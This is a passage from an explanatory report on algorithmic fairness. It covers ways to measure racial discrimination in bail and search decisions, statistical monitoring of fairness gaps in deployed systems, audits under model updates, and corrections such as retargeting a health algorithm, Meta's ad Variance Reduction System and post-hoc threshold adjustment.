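| Would not commit misconduct | 56 of 70 (80%) | 45 of 60 (75%) | 5 points |
| Would commit misconduct | 18 of 30 (60%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 10 points |
| Everyone | 74 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 9 points |

Of all 200 defendants, 65% would not commit misconduct and 35% would, so the average gap between people who would behave alike is

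0.65 × 5 + 0.35 × 10 = 6.75 points.

The other 2.25 points reflect the difference in risk between the groups.

Court records show how the 74 and the 65 behaved after release, but not how many of the original 100 in each group would have committed misconduct if all had been released. The rota makes it possible to estimate this, because it gives all the judges similar defendants. Suppose some judges release 60% of Black defendants, and 30% of those released commit misconduct. Other judges release 80%, and 35% of those released commit misconduct. If the trend continues, the figure for a judge who released everyone would be 40%, which is also the estimate for Black defendants as a whole.

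The method's weak point is its assumption that the trend continues past the most lenient judges. Arnold and colleagues tried several ways of extending the trend and reached similar conclusions. Using 595,186 cases decided by 268 judges, they estimated that 4.2 percentage points of a 6.8-point racial gap in release rates remained between people with the same potential for misconduct.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, then tested a machine learning model on the same cases. They withheld defendants' race from the model and set it to recommend release for 73% of defendants, the same share that judges released. It recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the gap was 7.9 points. With a simpler model, inspired by a widely used risk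 tool, this second gap was 6.7 points.

If courts had followed every recommendation, the machine learning model would have nearly doubled the unexplained gap from the judges' 4.2 points. Courts might not have followed them all, since Dane County's judges went against about a quarter of the recommendations they saw. The result is evidence against these particular models, not all algorithms. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) used the same rota to build models that removed this gap and predicted more accurately.

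### The outcome test

A simpler and older method, the outcome test, compares each group's success rate among the people selected. The argument is that if police searches find contraband less often in one group, officers must be searching that group on weaker evidence.

A test that compares how often searches succeed can be badly misleading. Suppose officers search everyone with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. In group A, half of the people they search have a 10% chance and half have a 20% chance, so 15% of searches succeed. In group B, half have a 10% chance and half have a 60% chance, so 35% succeed. The test suggests bias against group A, although the officers applied the same threshold to everyone.

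Success rates can also be equal when officers apply a double standard. For example, officers might search members of a third group whenever a search has at least a 5% chance of success. If half of those searched had a 5% chance and half had a 25% chance, 15% of searches would succeed. That is the same rate as for group A, even though the officers used a lower threshold for the third group.

The average misleads because it includes people far above the threshold. A better test includes only people close to the threshold, and differences between decision-makers can help identify them. Suppose one officer searches 100 people and finds contraband on 20, while a second officer with a similar beat searches 150 and finds it on 25. The 50 extra searches produced 5 extra finds, a success rate of 10%. If this rate is much lower for one group than for another, officers are probably using a lower threshold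 for that group. This reasoning assumes that the second officer would search everyone the first would.

Even this version misses one kind of discrimination. Suppose a judge cannot tell from the files which defendants are risky, but knows that misconduct is more common among Black defendants and therefore detains more of them. The judge may apply the same risk threshold to both races, in which case the test finds nothing. But among defendants who would have returned to court, Black defendants are more likely to be jailed than white ones. Arnold and colleagues found evidence of both this kind of discrimination and racial bias in New York, so an outcome test there would have missed the first.

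### Which differences should the comparison adjust for?

Organisations often answer a complaint about a gap by adjusting for income, criminal record or some other difference between the groups. Suppose a judge releases 90% of people without a criminal record and 50% of people with one. If 30% of white defendants and 60% of Black defendants have a record, the judge releases 78% of white defendants and 66% of Black ones:

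gap = (0.60 − 0.30) × (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.12.

The 12-point gap disappears when we adjust for criminal record. If records accurately reflect risk, the adjustment correctly accounts for a legitimate difference between the groups. But if Black defendants have more records only because police patrol their neighbourhoods more heavily, the adjustment hides an injustice. The release figures are the same in both cases, so we cannot use them to tell which is true.

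Arnold and colleagues use "omitted variables bias" for leaving out a legitimate difference and "included variables bias" for adjusting away part of the discrimination. In New York, adjusting for characteristics such as criminal history and type of crime would have reduced their 4.2-point estimate by 0.7 points. They prefer to adjust only for what the decision is supposed to be about, which in a bail hearing is how the defendant would behave if released, so a criminal record matters only as far as it predicts that behaviour.

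This rule is better than adjusting for everything in the file, but it doesn't remove the problem. Arnold and colleagues' measure of misconduct includes new arrests. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, Black defendants will seem riskier than they are, and the method will treat part of an unjust gap as justified. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that discrimination elsewhere, including in policing, may affect measured misconduct, and their estimate covers only what the release decision adds.

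*Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2023) splits a gap into a direct effect of group membership, an indirect effect through something that membership influences, and a spurious part due to other factors correlated with membership. This method leaves more of the choice to the decision-maker, who says which parts count as discriminatory. The split requires a diagram of what causes what, and two people who draw different diagrams can get different answers from the same data.

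They also object to comparing people by what would have happened to them. In their invented example, surgeons operate on cancer patients whose illness exceeds a certain severity. At any severity, surgery helps men and women equally, but more men are severely ill. The surgeons therefore treat 75% of the men and 25% of the women. Among patients whose lives surgery would save, they treat 87.5% of the men but only 50% of the women.

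This policy is unfair to women by the standard of Imai and colleagues, which compares people who would respond to a decision in the same way. Plecko and Bareinboim reply that surgeons cannot know in advance whom an operation will save. They ask instead whether patients with the same expected benefit have the same chance of surgery, and here they do. That seems the fairer way to judge the surgeons, who can act only on what they can measure. But passing this test is less reassuring about the policy, because severity may be badly measured. If biopsies made women's cancers look milder than they were, adjusting for severity would hide the reason women were missing out on surgery.

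## How is fairness monitored while a system runs?

Most automated decision systems run for years, and one that treats groups alike at first may not do so later. A monitor recalculates the disparity between groups as new decisions and outcomes arrive, and raises an alarm when the disparity grows too large.

The invented welfare office could build a monitor from its own records. Each record gives the date, the applicant's group (or an estimate of it), whether the model flagged the application and, later, what the investigation found. The office chooses a measure, such as the gap in false positive shares between groups, and calculates a margin of error, because the gap will vary by chance from week to week. It also needs a written alarm rule, set in advance, and a named person with the authority to pause the system.

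There is little agreement on what that person should do. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, which deals with clinical settings, leaves open whether and when a change in fairness justifies pausing a tool. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, quote practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on monitoring methods. Without a rule agreed in advance, a manager who receives an alarm can keep putting off a response.

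### Why weekly tests raise false alarms

Suppose the office tests each week's gap at the usual 5% level. A perfectly fair system then has a 5% chance of failing each test. Over a year of independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁵² = 0.93.

The office should expect two or three false alarms a year, and its staff will probably start to ignore them. Testing all the data collected so far, instead of each week's data separately, only delays false alarms, since one is certain to occur if the office keeps testing for long enough.

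Testing at the stricter 0.1% level each week keeps the risk of a false alarm over the whole year near 5%, but the office then needs data on more than twice as many people each week to detect the same gap equally reliably. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, tried a correction that halves the level with every test, so that the total risk never exceeds 5%. By the tenth test the level is about 0.005%, and on credit, census and insurance data this correction was slow to detect real unfairness.

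### A test that allows constant checking

Chugg and colleagues propose a different test, based on an imaginary gambler who doubts that the system is fair. She starts with $1. In each round she bets a quarter of her money that group A is flagged more often, then looks at one person from group A and one from group B. Her money grows by 25% if the system flags only the person from A, shrinks by 25% if it flags only the person from B, and otherwise stays the same.

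If the system flags both groups at the same rate, the bettor's gains and losses balance on average. Ville's inequality then limits her chance of ever turning $1 into $20 to 5%. The office can therefore check after every round and raise an alarm as soon as she reaches $20, with a total false alarm risk of at most 5%.

If the system flags 30% of group A and 20% of group B, detecting the gap typically takes about 225 rounds. If it flags 25% and 20%, detection takes about 840 rounds, even with the best stake. Halving the gap makes detection take roughly four times as long. The real method uses earlier rounds to set how much to stake and on which group.

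The office can also tolerate gaps up to a set size. The time needed to detect a larger gap then depends on how far it exceeds that limit. With a tolerance of 5 points, detecting a gap of 6 points takes roughly 25 times as long as detecting one of 10. The test remains valid when the model or the applicants change, but it may never detect a gap that opens and then closes again.

An alarm shows that a gap exists but not how large it is, so the office also needs confidence bounds. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness: A Runtime Perspective*, distinguish two kinds. A pointwise bound has a 95% chance of being right at any one moment chosen in advance. A uniform bound has a 95% chance of being right at every moment. Their formulas give these margins for a rate that never changes:

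| People observed | Pointwise margin | Uniform margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | ±9.4 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | ±3.1 points |
| 100,000 | ±0.4 points | ±1.0 point |

Constant checking therefore makes the margin more than twice as wide. These margins are for a single group. The uniform margin for the gap between two groups of 10,000 people each is about 6.4 points.

### Adding up small gaps

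A small gap that lasts for months can matter more than a single bad week. A cumulative-sum monitor, or CUSUM, is designed to find such gaps. Each week it calculates

new sum = old sum + this week's gap − allowance,

and replaces a negative result with zero. Suppose the office sets an allowance of 2 points and an alarm for any sum above 5.

| Week | Gap | Calculation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 2 | 1 |
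| 2 | 4 | 1 + 4 − 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 + 1 − 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 + 5 − 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 + 4 − 2 | 7, alarm |

No single week's gap was above 5 points, so checking each week alone against the same limit would have missed the pattern. Replacing negative sums with zero prevents a run of good weeks from offsetting later gaps and hiding a problem. A steady gap of 8 points triggers the alarm in the first week, a gap of 3 triggers it in the sixth, and a gap of 2 never does. The office therefore decides how much disparity it will tolerate when it sets the allowance. It would keep a second sum to catch gaps in the other direction.

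Chance can also trigger this alarm, and does so much more often when groups are small. Suppose the office wrongly flags 10% of both groups, so there is no true gap. With 450 people per group each week, the weekly gap has a standard deviation of about 2 points, and a false alarm occurs roughly once every 14 years. With 110 people per group, the standard deviation is about 4 points, and a false alarm occurs roughly every 15 weeks. An office that copies another's alarm rule without adjusting it for group size could therefore get far more or far fewer false alarms.

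Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied a cumulative sum to gaps in approval and similar decisions, with an allowance of 11 points and an alarm above 10. The monitor separated models that had never met the 10-point standard from those that had met it and later stopped meeting it. The drift was simulated, so the test doesn't show how the monitor would perform on a live system. Narla contrasts this monitor with Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, a commercial product that evaluates each window of live data separately.

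### How many people are enough?

Suppose the office wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, *p* and *q*, in a single test at the 5% level. The standard formula is

people needed per group = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)².

| Rates to tell apart | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |
| 10% and 15% | About 680 |
| 10% and 12% | About 3,800 |
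| 10% and 11% | About 14,700 |

A region with 50 minority applicants a week would take about a year and a half to reach 3,800. Amsterdam's live pilot screened fewer than 1,600 people in total. Even with unlimited majority applicants, the office would still need about 2,000 from the minority to tell 10% from 12%.

Pooling data from several regions or months gives larger samples but can hide a disparity. Suppose the model wrongly flags 10% of majority applicants in each of two regions of the same size, but 14% of minority applicants in the first and 6% in the second. The pooled gap is zero, although the model wrongly flags minority applicants more often than majority applicants in the first region. And if the office pools a year's data before testing, a problem that begins in January may go unnoticed until December.

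Partial pooling is a compromise. Each region starts with a typical rate, and its own data gradually takes over:

estimate = (people wrongly flagged + starting rate × weight) / (people seen + weight).

*Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to stop a new monitor from raising alarms over its first few cases. In a simulated company that hired 50% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, the monitor raised constant alarms after about 85 time steps. It raised no alarms for a company that hired 50% of each group.

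This method takes longer to detect high error rates in small groups. With a starting rate of 10% and a weight of 80, a region that has wrongly flagged 6 of 20 people gets an estimate of 14% instead of 30%. If its true rate is 30%, the estimate will typically take 80 people to reach 20%. That takes one month in a region with 80 applicants a month, but eight months in a region with 10. For very small groups, the office would probably learn more by having someone reread every file.

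### What do runtime monitors guarantee?

A runtime monitor is a program that checks another system while it operates. Cano and colleagues survey monitors that estimate a rate as an interval after every new observation. The monitors' guarantees depend on assumptions about how the rate can change.

| Assumption about the rate | What a monitor can estimate |
|---|---|
| None | The rate so far, but not the long-run rate |
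| It never changes | Past, present and future rates |
| It depends on a visible state that changes with fixed probabilities | Rates over a limited future period |
| It depends on a hidden state of this kind | The long-run rate, given extra assumptions |
| It shifts by a known amount after each outcome | The present rate and the average so far |

Without assumptions, a monitor can't guarantee anything about the long run, because a system that has refused everyone so far might approve everyone starting tomorrow. The last row resembles the lending models in which repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score, but someone must supply the monitor with the size of the shift.

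The average so far can also obscure a recent change. If a lender approved 60% of its first 900 applicants from a group and 40% of the next 100, its overall approval rate for the group is still 58%.

Hidden states make monitoring much harder. Suppose a lender switches between a policy that favours group A and one that favours group B, and keeps each for years. The groups do equally well in the long run, but a monitor that assumes a constant rate would confidently report a lasting bias during the first policy. To avoid this, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, assume that the system has already settled into its long-run pattern and that someone can put a limit on its mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes for the starting state to stop mattering. (Applicants refused under the first policy may not care that the second will favour their group.)

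The number of observations needed rises in proportion to the limit on the mixing time. In Henzinger and colleagues' simulated bank, which had 171 hidden states, that limit was about 170,000 steps. The monitor would have needed about a trillion observations to estimate the gap in approval rates to within 10 percentage points. After about 700 million steps, its interval still covered every possible value. No bank has that many applicants, so the guarantee is of no practical use to a bank. A tighter limit would help, and the monitor doesn't need one when all the states are visible. In tests of that simpler case, it updated its estimate in less than a tenth of a millisecond. These monitors only issue warnings, so someone must still decide what to change.

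### FairMon

A monitor is also of little use if the people responsible for a system can't set it up. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that makes setup easier. A rule for comparing detection rates in the COMPAS data takes 13 lines of code, down from 30 in the team's earlier work, because FairMon has built-in commands for conditional probabilities such as a group's false positive rate. The tool plots the rates as data arrives and marks violations with red bars.

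Large online platforms report their moderation decisions to a public EU database. Baumeister and colleagues used it to examine moderation on the Google Play Store in December 2025. Automated systems handled over 90% of decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content, the share often fell below 80% on weekdays but approached 100% at weekends. These figures show only how much of the moderation was automated. To find out whether German speakers were better or worse off, a monitor would need to count wrongful removals in each language.

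FairMon triggers an alarm when an estimated gap crosses a threshold. Its "confidence" setting is the weight given to the starting rate, not a 95% confidence level, so it doesn't limit the risk of a false alarm. Users have to choose the threshold and weight well, perhaps by testing them on simulated data. In Baumeister and colleagues' 2025 tests, random selection caused 187 times as many alarms as a rule designed to equalise acceptance rates when the weight was 80, but only about six times as many when it was 30.

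### When outcomes arrive late

The outcome of a decision may not be known for years. COMPAS predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, so a false positive can be confirmed only after two years without a new offence. Baumeister and colleagues replayed the COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, in date order, as if a monitor had been running. After the first two years, the monitor detected a gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants in less than a month. They consider the initial wait a minor drawback for a tool that courts use for a long time. But the scores dated from 2013 and 2014, so the alarm would have come after everyone in the data had been scored.

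Counting outcomes as they arrive creates a different error. Suppose 5% of loans default in their first year and another 5% in their second, in both groups. Of group A's 1,000 loans, 200 are two years old and 800 are one year old. Of group B's 1,000 loans, 800 are two years old and 200 are one year old. The default rate so far is 6% in group A and 9% in group B, although the groups are equally risky. The lender should compare loans of the same age, such as the share that default within 12 months among loans made at least 12 months ago. The COMPAS monitor likewise waits the full two years for every defendant.

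A lender could get an earlier warning by tracking missed payments in the first three months. This works only if borrowers who miss a payment are equally likely to default in both groups. Suppose 10% of borrowers in each group miss an early payment and nobody else defaults. Of those who miss a payment, 60% in group A go on to default, but only 30% in group B do because more of them have savings. The final default rates are then 6% and 3%, even though the two groups missed early payments at the same rate.

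Before relying on missed payments as an early indicator of default, the lender can test the relationship on older loans, separately for each group. It would have to repeat the test after changing its practices. For example, if staff start phoning everyone who misses a payment, fewer of those borrowers may default, and the old relationship will no longer hold. An early indicator is a good reason to investigate, but the lender still has to compare it with the final outcomes once they are known.

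### When the owner keeps changing the model

The owner may replace a model before all the outcomes of its decisions are known, but replacing it doesn't reliably close a gap between groups. *Emerging algorithmic bias* tested models that predict death, pneumonia and readmission after surgery, using 1,739,666 cases from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers trained the models on data from 2013 and checked their performance by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023. Gaps in performance between groups changed over time whether or not the models were updated. When gaps were changing, updates sometimes restored fairness and sometimes made the gaps worse. The updates were meant to maintain performance for the whole population, and they affected overall performance more than the gaps.

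An outside auditor has less information than the system's owner. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes an auditor who sends test cases to a model one at a time and sees only its answers and sometimes confidence scores. This method assumes the model stays fixed throughout the audit, which can take months. An earlier approach allowed updates only if the model's answers on the audited cases stayed the same, which in practice prevented almost any real change.

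In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) have a model's owner declare the class of models it may switch to. The auditor samples the current model's decisions, along with each person's group, and estimates the gap in selection rates between groups. A weak audit finds one model in the declared class with the same gap, within a tolerance. A strong audit tries to identify all such models, so that the owner can switch among them while keeping the gap within that tolerance.

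The sample needed depends on how many different models the owner wants to keep available. For a weak audit of a finite class, Ajarra and Basu give a sample size on the order of

(18 / tolerance²) × ln(8 × number of models / permitted risk of error).

With 1,000 possible models, a tolerance of 5 points and a 5% risk, this comes to about 86,000 decisions. A million possible models would raise the number only to about 136,000, but halving the tolerance would quadruple it. The auditor also needs enough people from each group. If one group supplies only a tenth of the sample, a related formula for infinite classes of models requires nearly three times as many people as an even split.

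For infinite classes of models, the sample size needed depends on a quantity called the SP dimension, which measures how many different ways the models can treat one group relative to the other. If there is no limit on the patterns that models in the class can fit, no finite sample is enough. An owner who wants a guarantee in advance therefore has to accept some limits on how the model can be changed.

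Even a successful audit only identifies models that preserve the current gap in selection rates, and that gap may already be unfair. The audit also assumes that the same kinds of people keep applying, and it doesn't cover what happens to them after the decision.

The owner therefore still has to monitor live results and decide whether to restart the count with each new version. A lender that retrains its model every month and restarts the count each time may never collect 3,800 people per group. If it combines all versions, it will have enough people to detect a lasting gap, but it may not know which version caused it. If the lender records the version with every decision, it can use the combined data to detect a gap and the separate counts to look for the cause.

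## How can future decisions be made fairer?

Monitoring can show a lender that one group is losing out, but somebody then has to change the system. The owner can change what the model predicts, move the thresholds, pay for more advisers or hospital places, or switch the system off. The right choice depends on the cause. For example, moving a threshold does little good if the model predicts the wrong thing, and a better model can't help students if no adviser has time to see them.

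### Predicting illness instead of cost

Many US health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used algorithm for choosing those patients. It predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that expensive patients are the sickest. These predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But care for Black patients cost roughly $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score where patients automatically qualified for the extra help, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

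Obermeyer and colleagues changed what the algorithm was trained to predict. If they had only lowered the threshold for Black patients, it would still have ranked people by cost within each race. Among models trained on the same patients, Black patients made up 14% of the highest-scoring group when the model predicted total cost and 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and tried a target that combined illness with cost. The combined target reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients who had the same score, by 84%. New York's regulators told UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the algorithm, to show that it did not discriminate or stop using it.

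The 84% comes from rescoring past patients. The actual increase in Black patients getting extra care would also depend on doctors' referrals and the number of places. A count of illnesses is also flawed, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses. Even so, changing the target is often the most powerful correction available, as it was in the simulated tax audits, where searching for underpaid tax instead of overclaimed credits reversed the racial gap.

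### Who sees a housing ad?

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an eligible audience, and Meta's software selects which of those people see the ad. It mostly picks people it predicts will respond, so an ad for a flat may reach mostly men even if the advertiser chose everyone in the city. The Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms* summarises a complaint that this software relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex, in violation of the Fair Housing Act. Meta settled in June 2022. It stopped using one targeting tool for housing ads and built the Variance Reduction System, or VRS.

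Variance here means the difference between the eligible audience and the people who actually see the ad. If women make up half the eligible audience but only 38% of the actual audience, the variance for sex is 12 percentage points. Once enough people have seen an ad, the VRS compares the two audiences and adjusts the ad's chances of winning later slots. It does this for sex and estimated race or ethnicity, according to IoT World Today's *Meta Unveils New Ad Algorithms to Settle DOJ Lawsuit*. RTTNews' *Meta, US Dept. of Justice Reach Settlement Over Discriminating Housing Ads* reports that Meta also planned to extend the system to job and credit ads.

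The Justice Department later announced that the two sides had agreed on compliance targets and that the court would have oversight through 27 June 2026. The targets applied to most housing ads. By the end of 2023, the variance had to be 10% or less on 91.7% of those ads for sex and on 81% for estimated race or ethnicity. According to Marketing Dive, the consultancy Guidehouse is the outside reviewer, and the court settles any disputes.

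Meta could meet these targets without showing a housing ad to more people. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) points out that the settlement counts impressions, the times an ad appears, rather than the people reached. If 50 men see an ad twice each and 20 women see it five times each, each sex accounts for 100 impressions, but the ad has reached two and a half times as many men as women. The terms also let Meta close a gap by levelling down. If 600 men and 400 women would have seen the ad, Meta could show it to 400 of each. Meta may also apply the VRS only to small advertisers.

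In the same evaluation, experiments with real ads showed that the VRS reduces variance but raises the cost of reaching each person. If that cost rose from 10 cents to 12.5, a $100 budget would reach 800 people instead of 1,000. Advertisers therefore pay for the correction, and users see fewer housing ads. The researchers' own method reached more people in every group at a lower cost, so the extra expense is avoidable. A target for the number of people reached in each group would have given Meta a reason to look for such a method.

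### Adjusting scores that someone else controls

Meta could rebuild its own system, but a college usually can't rebuild software it buys. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines early warning systems, which predict which new students will not finish their programmes so that advisers can contact them. The vendor controls the model, so the college can do little except adjust the model's scores afterwards, which researchers call post-hoc adjustment.

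McConvey and colleagues tested six such methods on records from a public college in Ontario. They could not run the methods on the vendor's model, so they trained a replacement of the same type and treated it as closed. The final test covered 42,138 students. Before any adjustment, the model flagged between about 8% and 25% of students in most groups, roughly as many as the advisers could handle.

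The model can err by missing a struggling student, who then gets no call, or by flagging a successful one, who takes up an adviser's time and may feel singled out. The table compares the unadjusted scores with two of the methods, MBS and GBCP. MBS is meant to make the model equally good at recognising successful students of each sex. GBCP flags about half of every group.

| | Women flagged | Men flagged | Struggling women missed | Struggling men missed | Successful women flagged | Successful men flagged |
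|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 12% | 23% | 56% | 41% | 3% | 7% |
| MBS | 4% | 9% | 84% | 73% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| GBCP | 51% | 52% | 12% | 12% | 41% | 37% |

MBS met its goal of reducing the gap between successful women and successful men, which almost disappeared. It did so by taking 4,842 students off the advisers' lists, and the published rates imply that roughly 3,400 of them later left or failed. McConvey and colleagues call this fairness theatre, because the measure on the college's dashboard improves while the errors affecting students stay the same or get worse.

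Two other methods sent their corrections to the wrong group. Both treat the smallest group as the disadvantaged one and move some of its members off the list. International students were the smaller group, but the model already flagged only 8% of them, compared with 24% of domestic students, and it missed a larger share of those who struggled. One method took 706 more international students off the list, about 580 of whom were struggling, which raised the share of struggling international students it missed from 56% to 77%. This was a mistake if a flag is a burden, because international students already bore less of it, and also if a flag is a form of help, because struggling international students were already less likely to get it.

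When McConvey and colleagues set the two methods to favour whichever group the model flagged most, one of them changed nothing. The other narrowed the gap in flags from 16 points to 9, but the share of struggling domestic students it missed rose from 44% to 50%. A college would see the smaller gap but might not notice that fewer students who needed a call were getting one.

The remaining two methods changed few predictions. Decoupled classifiers, which fit a separate adjustment for each group, changed 23 predictions in the test by age and none in the tests by gender and residency. No method worked well for the 42 students whose gender the college recorded as unknown, a category that includes non-binary students. The rates imply that only 18 of them succeeded and that the model flagged 6 of those, so one or two students can change the result considerably.

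The exact figures come from the researchers' replacement model, and a vendor's model might distribute its errors differently. "Struggling" is also a loose description, because the college counts anyone who doesn't finish on time as unsuccessful, including students who transferred or ran out of money. Even so, a method that equates a small group with a disadvantaged one will misidentify the disadvantaged group in any college where the smaller group is better off.

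### When does adjustment help?

Evidence from one college or one method cannot settle whether post-hoc adjustment is a good idea in general. Narla tested one method, which gives each group its own threshold, in eight evaluations covering areas such as bail, lending, health and education. The results depended heavily on the initial gap between groups' rates of predicted success, default or other outcomes. Where the gap was more than 20 percentage points, adjustment narrowed it in 9 of 14 tests. Where it was less than 5 points, adjustment widened it in 3 of 4.

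| Data | Gap before | Gap after | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law students passing the bar | 35.1 points | 3.0 points | Minority students' predicted pass rate rose from 64% to 96% of the majority's |
| School pupils passing maths | 23.5 points | 36.3 points | The method chose thresholds on cases the model had almost memorised |
| Farm loans | 0.9 points | 3.1 points | Predicted defaults rose from about 2% to 16–19% |
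| Consumer loans | 2.4 points | 1.8 points | Predicted defaults rose from under 4% to about 40% |

Most of the failures where the gap was large came from how Narla measured the gap, which was the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, however small the groups were. One test set contained only one Native American defendant, so that group's rate could only be 0% or 100%. When Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 people, adjustment narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 tests. The exception was the maths result, where the gap fell to 0.7 points when Narla chose the thresholds using fresh cases.

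The evidence that adjustment harms systems that are already nearly fair is weaker. It comes from four tests on two sets of loan data, and one of the three harmful results was a change of only 0.1 points. Such harm is still plausible, because a small error in choosing thresholds can easily exceed a gap of one point. The 14 tests with large gaps also provide less evidence than 14 independent tests would, because five of them use the same law school data.

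Before adjustment, the consumer loan model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Afterwards, it predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level. Only 20% of borrowers in the data defaulted, so at least half of those predicted to default would have repaid. If a lender refused everyone predicted to default, both poor and rich borrowers would be worse off than before the adjustment, even though the gap between them had almost closed. Part of the increase in predicted defaults may be unrelated to fairness, since the method also changed which kinds of accuracy the thresholds were meant to maximise, and Narla did not test that change separately.

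An owner who wants to adjust a model's thresholds should first check that the gap is large and that the groups are big enough to measure it, then choose the new thresholds on cases that were not used to train the model. After the change, the owner should check the rate for each group as well as the gap. Accuracy can also fall. On the law school data, the gap shrank by 96% to 97% for three types of model, but accuracy fell by 1 point for one of them and 16 points for another.

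### More capacity, or none

The method that flagged half of all students missed only 12% of struggling women and 12% of struggling men, compared with 56% and 41% before. But it looks impractical in a college with too few advisers. McConvey and colleagues give the example of 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, where each adviser would have 100 flagged students in the first weeks of term. With 30 advisers, each would have 50, the same as when 15 advisers handle a flag rate of 25%. The adjustment would then help many students who had been going without help. It would also flag about two in five successful students, so the advisers would need to offer help in a way that didn't label anyone a likely failure.

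Adding capacity avoids much of the argument over who goes without help, though it isn't always affordable. McConvey and colleagues cite research which found that, when resources are scarce, adding capacity can do more good than predicting more accurately who needs help. A college could compare the two by working out how many hours of advisers' time the prediction vendor's annual fee would buy.

Withdrawing a system is the right correction when nobody can tell what its decisions achieve, or when every available adjustment would harm people who were already badly served. The effect depends on what replaces the system. Amsterdam's welfare office went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had already found to be biased. A college that switched off its warnings and waited for students to ask for help might lose those too embarrassed to ask.

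### Steering towards a fair stable state

These corrections apply to one round of decisions, but a loan changes the borrower's situation before the next application. A lender that wants fair results in 20 years has to solve a sequential decision problem, which has five parts.

| Part | Meaning | Lending example |
|---|---|---|
| State | How things stand now | The share of each group with a high credit score |
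| Decision | What the lender does | The share of low scorers it approves |
| Transition | How the decision changes the state | Borrowers who repay move up to a high score |
| Reward | What the lender wants | Profit |
| Fairness constraint | What it must achieve for the groups | Equal shares of high scorers in the long run |

In an invented town, everyone has either a low or a high score. Each year, 20% of high scorers drop to a low score. If the lender approves a low scorer, the chance of moving up is 40% in group B but only 30% in group A, whose members have less to fall back on when a bill arrives. For each group,

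next year's share of high scorers = 0.8 × this year's share + approval rate × chance of moving up × (1 − this year's share).

If the lender approves half the low scorers in both groups, B settles at 50% high scorers and A at 43%, so the equal approval rate produces a permanent gap. If it approves two-thirds of the low scorers in A and half of those in B, both groups settle at 50%, wherever they start. For example, a group that starts with 10% high scorers reaches 26% after one year and 36% after two, and is within a point of 50% after eight.

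Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, turn this into a general method. The policymaker describes the fair state to aim for, and a computer searches for a fixed rule that brings the population to that state and keeps it there. The search is limited to rules under which people can eventually get from any score to any other, without moving in a fixed cycle. A theorem guarantees that under such rules each group will settle into one stable distribution of scores from any starting point. Among the rules that meet the fairness constraint, the computer picks the one with the highest reward.

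The researchers tested the method with US credit scores for white and Black borrowers, sorted into four bands. The lender wanted profit, but among people who would repay, it had to lend to nearly equal shares of each group. The scores settled into the same distribution from all ten starting points. The method's lending rule earned only slightly less than one that ignored fairness. Rules retrained at every step for immediate fairness were much less stable and achieved fairness by lending to everyone.

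A decision rule can be unfair on the way to a fair state, even if its early results look promising. In one simulation, a non-profit lender tried to maximize the number of people able to repay. For about 40 steps, its rule treated the groups more equally than a profit-seeking lender's rule did, but then it became highly unfair. Rateike and colleagues warn that early unfairness could damage public trust even if the rule eventually meets its goal. People who are refused loans early on may also benefit little from equality that arrives decades later.

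Sometimes no acceptable rule exists. If only 10% of approved low scorers in group A moved up each year, even approving all of them would leave A at 33% high scorers. The lender could still make the groups equal by approving only a quarter of the low scorers in B, which would bring B down to 33% as well. If equality were the only requirement, this levelling down would be acceptable, so the policymaker should also set a minimum share of high scorers for each group. If no rule meets both conditions, approvals alone won't be enough and group A needs something else, such as cheaper loans or savings to cover a bad month.

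### When does helping the worst-off first pay?

A welfare office that can help only a few people at a time must choose between those who would gain most now and those who are worst off. In *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics*, Wu, Abebe and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, helping the worst-off first does less good at the start but eventually produces higher average welfare.

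In Wu and colleagues' model, a person's welfare rises on average after help and falls without it, so the effect of help is the gain plus the loss it prevents. They also assume a Matthew effect, meaning that people who are doing well gain at least as much from help as others do and lose no more without it. The following numbers are invented.

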